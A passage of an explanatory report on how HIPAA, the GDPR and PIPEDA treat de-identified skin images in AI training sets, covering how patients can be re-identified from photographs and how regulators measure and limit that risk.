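# Health-data privacy law for AI training sets: how HIPAA, the GDPR and PIPEDA treat de-identified skin images

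## What do HIPAA, the GDPR and PIPEDA cover, and what do their terms mean?

Health-data privacy law governs who may collect, use and share information about patients. It affects artificial intelligence systems that recognise skin disease because they learn from large collections of photographs, most of which were originally part of medical records. In the United States, the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), implemented through its Privacy Rule. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Canada has the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), alongside several provincial laws. Each law stops applying once a photograph no longer counts as information about an identifiable person, but they have different standards for deciding when that is the case.

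HIPAA applies to certain health organizations and their contractors, while the GDPR applies to personal data held by almost anyone. PIPEDA covers commercial activity, though in several provinces local law applies instead.

### One photograph, from the clinic to the internet

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole on a patient's forearm. The clinical photograph, an ordinary camera image of skin, shows the mole, most of the forearm and the edge of a sleeve. The clinic files it under the patient's name. Later it goes to a hospital archive, then to a company that trains AI, then to a public website. The same thing happens in Boston, Lyon and Canada.

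The Boston dermatologist is probably a "covered entity", HIPAA's term for the people and organizations it binds directly. The definition, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, covers health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data from one format to another), and providers who send health information electronically as part of certain standard transactions, such as billing. A dermatologist who takes only cash and never sends such a transaction is outside HIPAA, however sensitive the photographs, though state law may still apply. The GDPR has no billing condition. The clinic in Lyon is a controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and the photograph is personal data as soon as the camera saves it.

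In Canada, the applicable law depends on the province. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *The Application of PIPEDA to Municipalities, Universities, Schools, and Hospitals*, counts doctors in private practice as carrying on a commercial activity, so PIPEDA applies to them unless the federal government has recognised a provincial law as "substantially similar". The Office's *Provincial laws that may apply instead of PIPEDA* lists four health privacy laws with that status, those of Ontario, New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Nova Scotia. Ontario's exemption covers custodians, the providers and institutions responsible for health records, when they collect, use or disclose information within the province, according to DWW's *Ontario health privacy law receives substantial similarity seal*. A dermatologist in Toronto therefore follows Ontario's health law, while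 one in Winnipeg may have to follow both PIPEDA and Manitoba's health privacy law, which lacks that recognition. Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have general private-sector laws that apply instead of PIPEDA to most organisations operating within them.

The clinic now refers the patient to a hospital and sends the photograph. In Boston, little changes because the hospital is also a covered entity. If it pays an outside firm to store its images, that firm becomes a business associate. *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, calls for a written contract that defines the firm's task and requires it to comply with the rules. Similarly, under the GDPR, the hospital in Lyon remains the controller, the storage firm is a "processor" acting on its behalf, and the two need a data processing agreement.

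In Canada, the same step can take the photograph outside PIPEDA. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considers that a public hospital's core activities are not trade or commerce, because the provinces have authority over hospitals and largely pay for them. Provincial law covers those activities instead, even if the hospital charges extra for a private room. If the hospital runs a parking garage, PIPEDA probably applies to the garage's records, but this does not bring patient records under the Act. Private hospitals should assume that PIPEDA applies to them unless a similar provincial law does.

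The three laws differ most in how they treat the developer. Suppose a company asks the hospital for the forearm photograph, and thousands like it, to train a product. HIPAA binds the company if it does this work for the hospital as a business associate. If the company receives the photograph for its own purposes, for example because the patient signed an authorisation, HIPAA generally binds only the hospital. *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards*, a page from the compliance vendor Accountable that carries the official answer to that question, explains that Congress did not let HHS use the privacy rule to regulate other kinds of private business. HIPAA also generally does not bind the maker of a phone app that has no tie to a covered entity when a patient uploads a photograph straight to the app.

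The GDPR does not have this gap, because a company in Lyon that trains its own product on the photograph is a controller with its own duties. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* that the regulation also covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

A Canadian company that plans to sell its product is engaged in commercial activity, so PIPEDA applies to it. This seems to be true even in Ontario, because the exemption there is for custodians, and an ordinary software company is not one. For a Montreal company, Quebec's private-sector law comes first, but PIPEDA applies once the photograph crosses a provincial or national border. PIPEDA usually does not cover a university laboratory, because research is part of a university's purpose.

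Finally, the company posts the images online for anyone to download. HIPAA would not let the hospital publish an identifiable photograph without the patient's authorisation, but it places no duty on a stranger who copies one. Under the GDPR, a published photograph of an identifiable person is still personal data. Whoever posts it is responsible for doing so, and a European company that downloads it for its own training takes on duties of its own. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Interpretation Bulletin* likewise explains that publicly available information can still be personal information, even when its availability exempts it from the consent requirement.

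In Canada, Bill C-36 would repeal the privacy part of PIPEDA and enact a separate statute, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Gowling WLG, *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*). The bill was introduced on 15 June 2026, and its next stage is second reading in the House of Commons (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026). Privacy reform was still before Parliament in late October, when Geist (2026) surveyed pending bills in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*. The new law would cover much the same activities as PIPEDA, judging by *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA* (Gittens, Poirier and colleagues, 2026). But it would widen "personal information" to include information inferred about an individual, and a model's guess at a named patient's diagnosis seems to be an example. PIPEDA governs until the bill passes and takes effect.

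### Why developers want more than the picture

A training set is the collection of examples a model learns from. For skin disease, each example usually pairs a photograph with the correct diagnosis, ideally one that a laboratory confirmed from a tissue sample. During training, the software goes through the collection repeatedly, comparing the model's predicted diagnosis for each photograph with the correct one and adjusting the model's internal numbers to reduce the error.

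The model learns any pattern that helps it classify the images, including accidental ones. If the doctors who supplied the images often placed a ruler beside moles that worried them, the model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. Developers want many images from different clinics, cameras and patients so that no accidental pattern appears in all of them.

Developers also want metadata, the information stored in or beside an image file. Age matters because the same dark spot is more worrying at 70 than at 20. Body site matters because moles on the palms and soles have different patterns from moles elsewhere. Skin tone matters because inflammation that looks red on pale skin can look brown or purple on dark skin. Without skin-tone labels, developers also cannot easily check whether the model does worse on one group of patients than on another. The diagnosis is what the model learns to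 predict.

Developers also want a code for each patient because it helps them test a model fairly. They usually test on photographs that were not used in training. If one picture of a forearm is in the training set and another picture of the same forearm is in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the arm. A patient code lets the developer keep all of one person's pictures in the same set.

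Age, region, body site, diagnosis and a code that links several pictures improve a training set, but they also make it easier to identify the person pictured.

### Identifiers, keys and the states of a file

A direct identifier, such as a name, a record number or a full-face photograph, identifies one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as age, region or a rare diagnosis, does so only in combination with other details. Hallaj and colleagues call indirect identifiers "quasi-identifiers" and list many, including profession, income, marital status, dates and diagnosis codes.

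Re-identification means connecting a record or image to the person it came from after someone has removed its identifiers. This can take investigation using outside sources, or just the key, which is the separately held table or secret that links a code in the dataset to a patient. Singling out, which falls short of re-identification, means isolating one person's record within the dataset without necessarily learning their name. Hallaj and colleagues coin the term "pseudo-reidentification" for something close to singling out, in which software finds a pattern unique to one person and only the link to a name is missing. They consider actual re-identification of research data by outsiders very unlikely today, but expect better technology to make that link easier to find.

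Pseudonymised data can be linked to a person only with additional information, such as a key, that is kept separately and protected. Anonymised data no longer relate to an identifiable person under the applicable law's test, so that law does not cover them. De-identified data meet a particular law's standard for removing identifying details, so the term means little unless the law is named.

Here is the record that goes with the Boston photograph, for an invented patient, in each state.

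| State | Name or code | Age | Place | Date taken | Site and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the clinic holds it | Ellen Marsh, record 448213 | Born 9 May 1978 | Boston, ZIP code 02115 | 14 March 2026 | Left forearm, benign mole |
| Pseudonymised | P-0172 (clinic holds the key) | 47 | Boston | March 2026 | Left forearm, benign mole |
| De-identified under HIPAA | P-0172 (clinic holds the key) | 47 | Massachusetts | 2026 | Left forearm, benign mole |
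| Anonymised, if the picture allows it | None | 40–49 | None | None | Forearm, benign mole |

The second and third rows look similar and contain the same code. HIPAA allows a covered entity to leave a code in de-identified data if it meets conditions on how it makes the code and guards the key. The third row can therefore fall outside HIPAA, but it would count as pseudonymised under the GDPR. It would still be personal data for the clinic, which has the key. Whether it is also personal data for a developer who cannot get the key is harder to decide and depends on the GDPR's own test.

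The table has no column for the image itself, and editing a spreadsheet does not remove a tattoo or scar from the image. Even a photo of a plain forearm may match the original, which is still stored in the hospital archive under the patient's name. The last row therefore includes a condition.

### What turns on the boundary

If a photograph is still identifiable, a developer has to justify having it. The GDPR requires a lawful basis for every use. If that basis is consent, it has to be specific and informed, and the patient can withdraw it at any time. PIPEDA and the provincial laws that apply in its place are based on ten fair information principles, which include consent and limits on purpose and retention. HIPAA has no general right to deletion, but it restricts how a covered entity may use or share a patient's image for anything beyond treatment, payment and running the organisation.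 It also has a category between identifiable and de-identified data, the "limited dataset", which a hospital can share for research under a data use agreement.

These duties are hard to meet with training sets. A hospital took the forearm photograph to care for a patient, and training a commercial product is a different purpose. Developers copy datasets, merge them, and reuse them for models that nobody had planned when the patient signed a consent form. If the patient withdraws consent, someone must find the photograph in every copy and decide what to do about any model already trained on it. Sending the dataset to engineers abroad also triggers rules on exporting data.

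Once images fall outside these laws, most of these restrictions no longer apply. The developer can keep the images indefinitely, reuse them, sell them or send them overseas without going back to the patient. Hallaj and colleagues point out that ethical, legal or institutional constraints may still apply to data that HIPAA no longer regulates, and a hospital can add its own limits by contract. But any developer still has a strong reason to say that its images are outside the laws' scope.

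The word "de-identified" causes trouble because its legal effect depends on the jurisdiction. Under HIPAA, it is a legal status. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* names two ways to reach it, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination, and data that pass either one are no longer protected health information. The GDPR has no such category, so the question in Europe is always whether the data are pseudonymised or anonymous. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada does not accept de-identified data as anonymous if there is a serious possibility of linking them back to someone. A hospital in Lyon therefore cannot assume that photographs are anonymous just because an American dataset's download page calls them "de-identified".

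## How can a person be recognised from a photograph of their skin?

A photograph of a patient's skin can identify them even after their name is removed from the record. It may show a face, a tattoo, fingerprints or a pattern of moles, which varies from person to person. The image file may record when and where the photograph was taken, and another copy may be online with a name beside it. Anyone can already use some of these methods with free software. The evidence for others comes from police research or other kinds of medical image, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to dermatology datasets.

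### Matching images and naming people

Matching shows that two images come from the same person, but naming that person also takes a reference image with a name attached. A researcher who finds the same forearm in two public datasets does not know whose it is, though the match can still do harm because one dataset may list a diagnosis that the other leaves out. The researcher would know whose forearm it was if the second image came from the patient's own social media page.

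A search gets harder as the gallery, the collection of reference images, grows. Comparison software gives each pair of images a score and accepts pairs above a threshold. Its false-match rate is the share of pairs from different people that it accepts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a search through a gallery of one million people produces about 100 false candidates. If the software also finds the right person, they are one of about 101 candidates.

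Metadata can shorten that list. The HIPAA de-identified record of Ellen Marsh, the invented Boston patient, describes her as a 47-year-old from Massachusetts. About 2% of Americans live in Massachusetts, so if the gallery mirrors the US population and lists home states, only about two of the 100 false candidates live there. A little over 1% of Americans are 47, so probably neither of the two is the right age. Someone could therefore identify her by combining her state and age with an image match that is too weak to identify her by itself.

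### Faces, tattoos and objects in the frame

People are easiest to recognise from their faces because public face-search tools already exist. A clinical photograph of acne or rosacea can show as much of the face as a passport picture. In *Re-identification of anonymised MRI head images with publicly available software*, Steeg, Bohrer and colleagues (2024) used FaceCheck.ID, a free website that compares an uploaded face with more than 800 million images from the web. To check that the site worked, they uploaded an ordinary photograph of each of four volunteers, and the top result was correct every time. The test was easy because they had recruited only people with photographs online, but many patients have photographs online too.

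Cropping the picture to a cheek or an ear makes automatic search harder, though a relative might still recognise the patient. In *Face Finder*, Park, Liao and colleagues say that facial moles, freckles and scars are of limited use by themselves for identifying one person, but find them helpful for narrowing a large gallery of faces and for telling identical twins apart.

Police already search for people by their tattoos. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, publishes guidance on photographing scars, marks and tattoos to improve database searches. These searches usually give an investigator a list of candidates. In *Tattoo Image Search at Scale* (2018), the accuracy of the first result fell by about 30% when the researchers added 300,000 background images to the gallery. Different people can also have the same tattoo design. In *The Individuality of Relatively Permanent Pigmented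 or Vascular Skin Marks*, Nurhudatiana, Kong and colleagues give the example of a Harley-Davidson gang tattoo that many people share.

An outsider who downloads a skin dataset cannot search a police gallery, but an ordinary image search may find a custom tattoo design that the patient or the tattoo artist has posted online. A friend or colleague who knows the tattoo can recognise the patient without searching. They can also recognise the patient from an unusual ring or watch, a work uniform, or a familiar room in the background. A hospital wristband can show the patient's name.

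The ridges on fingers, palms and soles can also identify a person. A photograph of hand eczema or a wart can include a fingertip. Dermatologists also take close-ups of moles on palms and soles, because how the pigment follows the ridges helps them tell a harmless mole from a melanoma. Fingerprint examiners compare the points where ridges end or split, and police and border agencies hold large galleries of named prints. Whether a clinical photograph could be matched to a print in such a gallery depends on its focus, its angle and how much ridged skin it shows. People with access to an official gallery are best placed to try.

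### The image file and its copies

Phones and digital cameras write data into each image file, often including the time and the device model, and sometimes the location. If only one patient had an appointment at 10:40 on 14 March, anyone with the clinic's appointment list can use the time stamp to identify the patient in a picture taken at that minute. A device serial number can also link pictures that a developer has spread across several datasets.

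Dermatology researchers have good reasons to want some of this information. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, describes guidelines from a working group of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which runs a large public archive of skin images. The group asks developers to disclose the file data that cameras record and to list the patient's location, medical centre, age, sex and ethnicity or race with each image. These details let outsiders check what kinds of patients a model learned from, but they also give outsiders more indirect identifiers.

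The text stored with a hospital image can include the patient's name. Many hospitals use DICOM, a standard format that stores a medical image with dozens of text fields. According to the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023), operators sometimes type patient identifiers and contact information into fields meant for describing the study.

A second copy of the same photograph can be more useful for identifying a patient than any feature of their body. Software can shrink a picture to a coarse grid, record which parts are lighter or darker, and turn the result into a short code. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality barely changes the code, so copies are easy to find. The software can then compare a possible match with the first picture in detail, down to the hairs and reflections. This works even when the skin shown is too plain to identify anyone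 in a new photograph.

If a doctor publishes a photograph of an unusual case in a medical journal, with the patient's age, occupation, travel history and the name of the hospital, anyone can link these details to the same photograph in a training set. The patient may also have posted the photograph on a forum under their own name to ask what the rash was. Hospital staff could match it to the original in their archive.

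### How much a pattern of moles could reveal

Almost everyone has a few moles, so moles could identify a person even when a photograph shows no face, tattoo or jewellery. If a patch of skin is divided into 100 equal cells and has five moles, each in a different cell, there are 75,287,520 possible arrangements. If every arrangement is equally likely, the chance that a stranger with five moles has the same one is about 1 in 75 million.

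Information theory measures this in bits, each of which halves the number of people who fit. The 75 million arrangements of five moles give about 26 bits. Singling out one of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth takes about 33, so five moles are not enough. If everyone had five moles on that patch, about 110 people would share each arrangement on average. But a search rarely has to cover everyone on Earth. Among the seven million or so residents of Massachusetts, the expected number of people with the same arrangement by chance is less than 0.1.

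Real moles carry less information than this. Many patches of skin have fewer than five, and the single mole on Ellen Marsh's forearm could be in any of 100 cells, which gives less than seven bits. Moles also cluster, which makes some arrangements much more likely than others. If sun exposure confined everyone's moles to the same half of the grid, five moles could be arranged in only about 2.1 million ways, or 21 bits.

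Skin also changes, as new moles appear through childhood and adolescence and surgeons remove some of them. A mole in a training image, in particular, may no longer be on the patient, because the most reliable diagnoses come from tissue samples, and taking a sample can remove the mole.

Measurement errors matter even more. Two photographs of the same skin never line up perfectly, so matching software has to allow for a mole that it misses or puts in the wrong cell. If it accepts four matches out of five, the chance that a stranger is wrongly matched rises from 1 in 75 million to about 1 in 158,000. A search of one million people would then return about six false matches.

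Research on mole tracking gives an idea of how often software fails to match a mole correctly between images. Doctors use this software to follow a patient's moles between visits, so it compares images already known to show the same person. In *Monitoring of Pigmented Skin Lesions Using 3D Whole Body Imaging* (2022), software correctly tracked 32 of 34 moles between the first two sessions, but only 24 of 34 between the second and third. In the third session, reflections hid some moles and an unusual pose hid others. If software has an independent 70% chance of finding each of five moles, it finds all five only about 17% of the time.

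*Skin Lesion Correspondence Localization in Total Body Photography* (2023) lists other causes of failure, including a new tattoo, a large change in body shape, and an armpit that is open in one scan and closed in the other. Tracking has since improved. *Revisiting Lesion Tracking in 3D Total Body Photography* (2024) used 25,000 pairs of lesions from 198 people, and its method placed 89.9% of them within 10 millimetres of the right spot. For people with more than 200 lesions, matching accuracy was 98.2%. None of these studies tested whether software that measures moles could identify one patient among many people.

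### What forensic tests on skin found

The best direct evidence on identification comes from forensic research. In a 2008 US trial for child sexual abuse, a dermatologist compared marks on the defendant's skin with those in the evidence photographs. The method was challenged in court because nobody had studied how distinctive such patterns are.

The dermatologist, Noah Craft, then joined Nurhudatiana and colleagues in a study of 269 men's backs. They counted moles, lentigines (flat brown spots), cherry hemangiomas (small red growths of blood vessels) and seborrheic keratoses (slightly raised growths that become common with age). All four usually last at least six months. The team left out freckles, which fade and darken with sun exposure. Nearly 99% of the men had at least one lasting mark, and 213 had at least seven.

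The researchers first checked whether the marks were scattered at random. On backs with 6 to 49 marks, 124 of 161 patterns passed the test. On backs with 50 or more, only four of 61 passed, because the marks on the rest clustered. The matching experiment used only the 124 sparse patterns that passed. For 94 of these men, the team had a second photograph from a week later. A trained researcher located the marks by eye, and software compared their positions. The software accepted 91 of the 94 pairs from the same man (96.81%) and wrongly accepted 0.17% of 11,562 pairs from different men. At that rate, searching photographs of one million people would produce about 1,700 false candidates.

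The team also calculated how often two strangers' marks would coincide by chance:

P = C(m, p) × C(M − m, n − p) / C(M, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. M is the number of positions on the back that the method can distinguish, m and n are the numbers of marks in the two photographs, and p is the number of marks that coincide. The team's error tolerance was about 4% of the torso's height, which makes M about 75. The calculation is therefore the same as in the grid example, but with slightly fewer cells.

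If both photographs show seven marks, the probability that all seven would coincide by chance in two different people is about 5 in 10 billion. A search through 100 million people would have about a 5% chance of a false identification. If only six of the seven marks coincide, the probability of a chance match is nearly 500 times higher. If only five do, a search through one million people would find about 24 strangers who match equally well.

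These odds apply to sparse, scattered marks on men's backs in sharp photographs with a standard pose, not to people with many clustered moles. The researchers also list the lack of Black subjects as a limitation. Earlier medical studies they cite found averages of 2 to 11 moles on the whole body in Black people and about 15 to 61 in white people, so identification from skin marks probably exposes white patients more than Black patients.

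Trained people can match photographs of skin without software. In *Relatively Permanent Pigmented or Vascular Skin Marks for Identification*, a pilot study from a 2014 forensic science meeting, four dermatology physicians compared 25 "evidence" images with 50 reference images. The 75 images came from 51 people. The physicians never picked the wrong person, and on average they missed 6% of the matches. That is a good result, but the set of reference images was very small.

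A mostly automated search did worse. Nurhudatiana and Kong, in *On Criminal Identification in Color Skin Images*, used 1,200 photographs of 283 people's backs, with varying poses and camera angles. They allowed manual correction if the software failed to separate the skin from a complicated background. The software then found the marks and compared them with a gallery of 420 images. It put the right person first in 76.79% of searches and among the first ten in 88.97%. After the researchers added 800 simulated patterns to the gallery, the right person still came first in more than 70% of searches.

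The researchers also tested forearms and thighs. Their software detected between zero and six marks on each one, so they added vein patterns, which other software can estimate from an ordinary colour photograph. Using veins and marks together put the right person first in 66.0% of searches for right forearms and 59.8% for left forearms. For thighs, the figures were 37.3% and 33.5%. Adding marks to veins improved the result by less than five percentage points in each case. The repeat photographs were taken only a week or two after the originals, and the galleries held a few hundred images at most.

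This software is more than a decade old, and current image models would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much. No one seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 on re-identifying the patients in a dermatology dataset.

### What X-rays and scans suggest

Newer methods have produced much stronger results on other medical images. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They trained a neural network to match X-rays by patient, using 800,000 pairs of images, half of them from the same patient. They then tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients who were not in the training data.

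The network classified 95.55% of the test pairs correctly. Its AUC was 0.994, which means it scores a random pair of X-rays from the same patient higher than a random pair from different patients 99.4% of the time. In searches of the collection for the most similar image, the top result came from the same patient 99.6% of the time. The version of the network that was best at recognising same-patient pairs still recognised 86% of them when the two X-rays were taken twelve years apart.

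None of this produces a name, so an attacker would need an X-ray from a known person, which the network could then link to a diagnosis in the public dataset. Searching a large gallery would also return many false matches. The network wrongly accepted about 1.8% of pairs from different patients, which would mean around 18,000 false candidates in a gallery of one million people.

Gaspar Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues (2025) also found that larger groups are harder to search. They wanted to detect patients who appear in more than one open dataset, since such overlaps inflate a model's test results. On the same X-ray collection, their system scored 99.10% when it chose among 20 people with one reference image each. With 500 people, the score fell to 90.06%, even with five reference images each.

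Steeg and colleagues identified people by name from medical images. They used free software to turn MRI scans of their four volunteers' heads into pictures of faces, then uploaded the pictures to FaceCheck.ID. The site found two of the four people. The process took no more than ten minutes per image, and the person who did it had no special training in radiology or image computing. The correct photograph ranked first for one volunteer and fourth for the other, among more than 70 results each. A third volunteer appeared after the researchers added the hairstyle from that person's own photograph. Removing the face from the scan prevented the two original identifications.

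Four volunteers are enough to show that the attack is possible, but too few to estimate how often it would work. Larger studies have used closed galleries. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* that Microsoft's commercial face recognition could re-identify people from brain scans with up to 98% accuracy. Microsoft has since restricted access to its service.

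Other work suggests that attackers may not have to build a recognition system from scratch. In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) extracted numerical features from retinal scans using unmodified foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of images and adaptable to many tasks. They then trained only a small classifier to recognise people from those features. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) concludes that retinal anatomy is a powerful identifier and could be used to link patients across databases. *MirrorNet* (2026) describes a method for recovering an identifying picture of a person from a CT scan, but leaves a formal estimate of the re-identification risk to later work.

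These results carry over only partly to skin. The MRI result applies directly to photographs of faces, because the scan contained a face, but it is little help in judging a photograph of a forearm. The X-ray network relied mostly on the shape of the ribs and lungs, which change slowly and appear in nearly every chest X-ray. A picture of a lesion shows a small area without such stable structures, and the lesion may grow, fade or disappear.

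The training method could carry over to skin photographs more easily. The X-ray network's AUC rose from 0.861 with 100,000 training pairs to 0.990 with 800,000. Dermatology collections that keep a code for each patient contain the same kind of pairs, because the code shows which images come from the same person. A network trained on them might learn to use skin texture, veins and hair as well as moles, but this has not been tested.

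### Close-ups, limbs and whole bodies

The risk of being recognised depends heavily on how much skin the picture shows. The table compares three common types of image when they contain no face.

| Image | What could identify the patient | Evidence from skin | What would supply a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic close-up | The lesion and a small patch around it; ridges on palms and soles | No identification test found | A named copy of the same image |
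| Limb photograph | A few marks, veins, scars, tattoos, jewellery | Forearms: right person first in 60–66% of searches (Nurhudatiana and Kong) | A named photograph of the same limb |
| Total-body photography | Up to hundreds of marks, plus scars, tattoos and body shape | Backs alone: right person first in 77% of searches (Nurhudatiana and Kong) | A named photograph showing enough of the same skin |

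A dermoscopic image is a magnified picture of a lesion taken through a handheld instrument called a dermatoscope. It usually leaves out the neighbouring moles, so it lacks the pattern that forensic examiners use to identify people. The most realistic ways to identify the patient are to find another copy of the picture or to use its metadata. Someone with a second close-up of the same lesion could perhaps match the two, but few people post dermoscopic images of themselves under their names.

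Photographs of limbs vary much more in how easily they identify someone. Ellen Marsh's forearm has one mole and no tattoo, so a stranger would struggle to find her even with a good gallery. If she had a custom tattoo there, the stranger could trace her in a few minutes. A developer therefore cannot assign the same level of risk to every picture of an arm.

Total-body photography records nearly the whole skin surface, often as a 3D model, and a patient with many moles may be almost impossible to confuse with anyone else. Clustering and measurement errors reduce the identifying information, but these images contain far more of it to begin with. Finding the patient's name still requires a reference image, but a beach photograph might show enough of their back or chest.

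Cutting a total-body image into close-ups removes most of this pattern, as long as the close-ups can't be linked to each other. If the dataset keeps a patient code and the exact position of each lesion, anyone with the data can place the close-ups on a map of the body and recover part of the pattern.

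## How is re-identification risk measured, and how low is low enough?

HIPAA, the GDPR and PIPEDA all allow some risk of re-identification. HIPAA's expert method allows a "very small" risk, and Canada's federal test is whether there is a "serious possibility" of identification, but neither standard is numerical. Statisticians and regulators have developed methods to estimate the risk and set limits on it. The usual method is to count how many people a record could describe. This works for the age, region and diagnosis that accompany a skin image, but much less well for the image itself.

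### Counting the people who fit a record

The most common measure is k-anonymity, which the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its indirect identifiers with at least k − 1 others. If five records describe women in their forties from the same region, someone looking for one of those women has a 1 in 5 chance of picking her record. When k records match, the risk is therefore at most 1/k. It is lower if the person being sought might not be in the dataset. The smallest group of matching records determines k for the whole dataset.

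Suppose the record attached to a skin image lists a woman's age range (40 to 49), her region and her rare skin condition. The region has 400,000 residents, women in that age group make up 7% of them, and the condition affects 1 in 7,000 of those women.

400,000 × 0.07 ÷ 7,000 = 4

About four people match, so the risk is 1/4, or 0.25. If the record gives only the country, which has 8 million people, about 80 match and the risk is 1/80, or 0.0125. Leaving out the region cuts the risk to a twentieth, and the developer still has the image, age band and diagnosis.

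Four is only an average. If cases occur independently, more than one in five regions of this size would have just one or two such patients. The national figure is steadier and would rarely fall below 60.

This example uses the number of matching people in the population, while k-anonymity uses the number of matching records in the dataset. If only one of the four women is in the dataset, her record is unique there, but an outsider who doesn't know which of them took part still has four candidates. Her sister, who drove her to the clinic and knows that it contributed its images, has only one candidate. The population count is therefore safe to use only if nobody with access to the dataset is likely to know who is in it.

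A large group also doesn't protect a fact that all its members share. If 20 records have the same age band and region and all list melanoma, a neighbour who knows that a woman's record is among them learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

### Adding the chance that someone tries

A fuller formula includes the chance that anyone makes an attempt:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

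Ontario's privacy commissioner uses this formula in *De-Identification Guidelines for Structured Data*, which the office updated in October 2025. The process has twelve steps, according to DWW's *Ontario releases updated deidentification guidelines*. BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025) summarizes them. The custodian decides whether the release will be public or restricted, sorts the variables into direct and indirect identifiers, and removes or masks the direct ones. The custodian then rates how badly re-identification would invade patients' privacy. The risk can be as high as 9% if the impact would be low, but must be below 5% if it would be high.

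Next, the custodian estimates the chance of a deliberate attack by an insider, of accidental recognition by someone who knows a patient, and of a data breach. It multiplies the highest of these by the chance that re-identification would succeed, which comes from the group sizes in the data. If the result is over the limit, the custodian makes the data coarser and calculates again. Custodians typically reassess the risk every two or three years. BLG notes that the statutes set the legal test, but expects an organisation that follows this process and stays under the limit to satisfy the regulator.

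For a public release, the guidelines set the chance of a re-identification attempt at 1. For an insider attack on restricted data, they give a table of values, in which the chance is 0.3 if security is moderate and the insider is moderately able and motivated (Palisson, 2026, *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l'anonymisation des renseignements personnels*).

| Release | Chance of an attempt | Risk with region (4 matches) | Risk with country only (80 matches) |
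|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Restricted access, moderate security and threat | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.004 |

The record with the region fails both limits as a public download. Under restricted access, it meets the 9% limit but not the 5% limit, which could well apply to a photograph of a rare disease. The record with only the country meets the limits in every case. These figures use population counts, but the guidelines illustrate the limit by counting matching rows in the dataset, which is stricter when the dataset includes only some of the patients.

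Palisson, a Canadian privacy specialist, thinks the formula is badly flawed. He argues that publishing a dataset does not make an attack certain, comparing the vaccination records of olive pickers in 1950s Provence with a list of terminal cancers among heads of state. He also objects to the table of values, which implies that a dataset with weak security has a 40% chance of being attacked even by an insider with little skill or motivation.

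He is right that these are poor forecasts, but assuming an attack on public data is a reasonable precaution, because nobody can recall a published dataset or predict who will want it in ten years. The objection matters more for restricted data, where a value of 0.3 with little evidence behind it cuts the calculated risk by more than two thirds and can make a failing dataset pass.

### Where the 0.09 limit comes from

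A risk of 0.09 corresponds to a group of 11 people, since 1/11 is about 0.09. The 5% limit corresponds to 20.

The lower of these two standards of protection also appears in drug regulation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada both publish clinical trial reports that companies submit, and the EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) cover both publication schemes. The EMA recommends a threshold of 0.09 or lower, according to a paper by Parexel, a company that runs clinical trials. The agency encourages companies to calculate the risk, but only one of the 11 procedures it published in 2021 used a quantitative approach.

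The threshold for acceptable risk is a convention. Palisson quotes the Ontario guidelines' explanation that their limits are consistent with earlier data releases in Canada and abroad. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, a presentation on the agency's own scheme, reported "limited confidence" in the assumptions behind the assessments, including the threshold.

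The main argument for calling a 9% chance of identification "very low", as regulators do, is that an intruder choosing among 11 people would be wrong ten times out of 11 and could not tell which guess was right. The ICO does not treat an educated guess as a disclosure of personal data, even if it is correct. This argument depends on the 11 people being indistinguishable, so it fails if the intruder has anything else to compare, such as a photograph.

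### The UK and EU tests

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not set a numerical limit on re-identification risk. Under its "motivated intruder" test, an organisation considers whether someone who wants to identify a person in the data would be likely to succeed. The ICO assumes the intruder is reasonably competent, can use resources such as the internet, libraries, public documents, social media and AI chatbots, and is willing to make enquiries or advertise for information. Possible intruders include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners, and researchers who want to show that the anonymisation is weak. If the data are valuable enough, the organisation should also consider intruders who use specialist equipment or break the law. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of a 2025 change in UK data law.

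An organisation can run the test itself or hire outsiders. It could give a tester 100 randomly chosen skin images with their metadata, and a week to name the patients using face search, image search and social media. If the tester names nobody, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The test could also miss rare cases. If one patient in 1,000 has a name tattooed on her arm, a random sample of 100 would include no such patients about 90% of the time.

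EU regulators divide the problem into singling out, linkability and inference. These three tests come from a 2014 opinion, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, plans to replace. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft restates the tests as three criteria:

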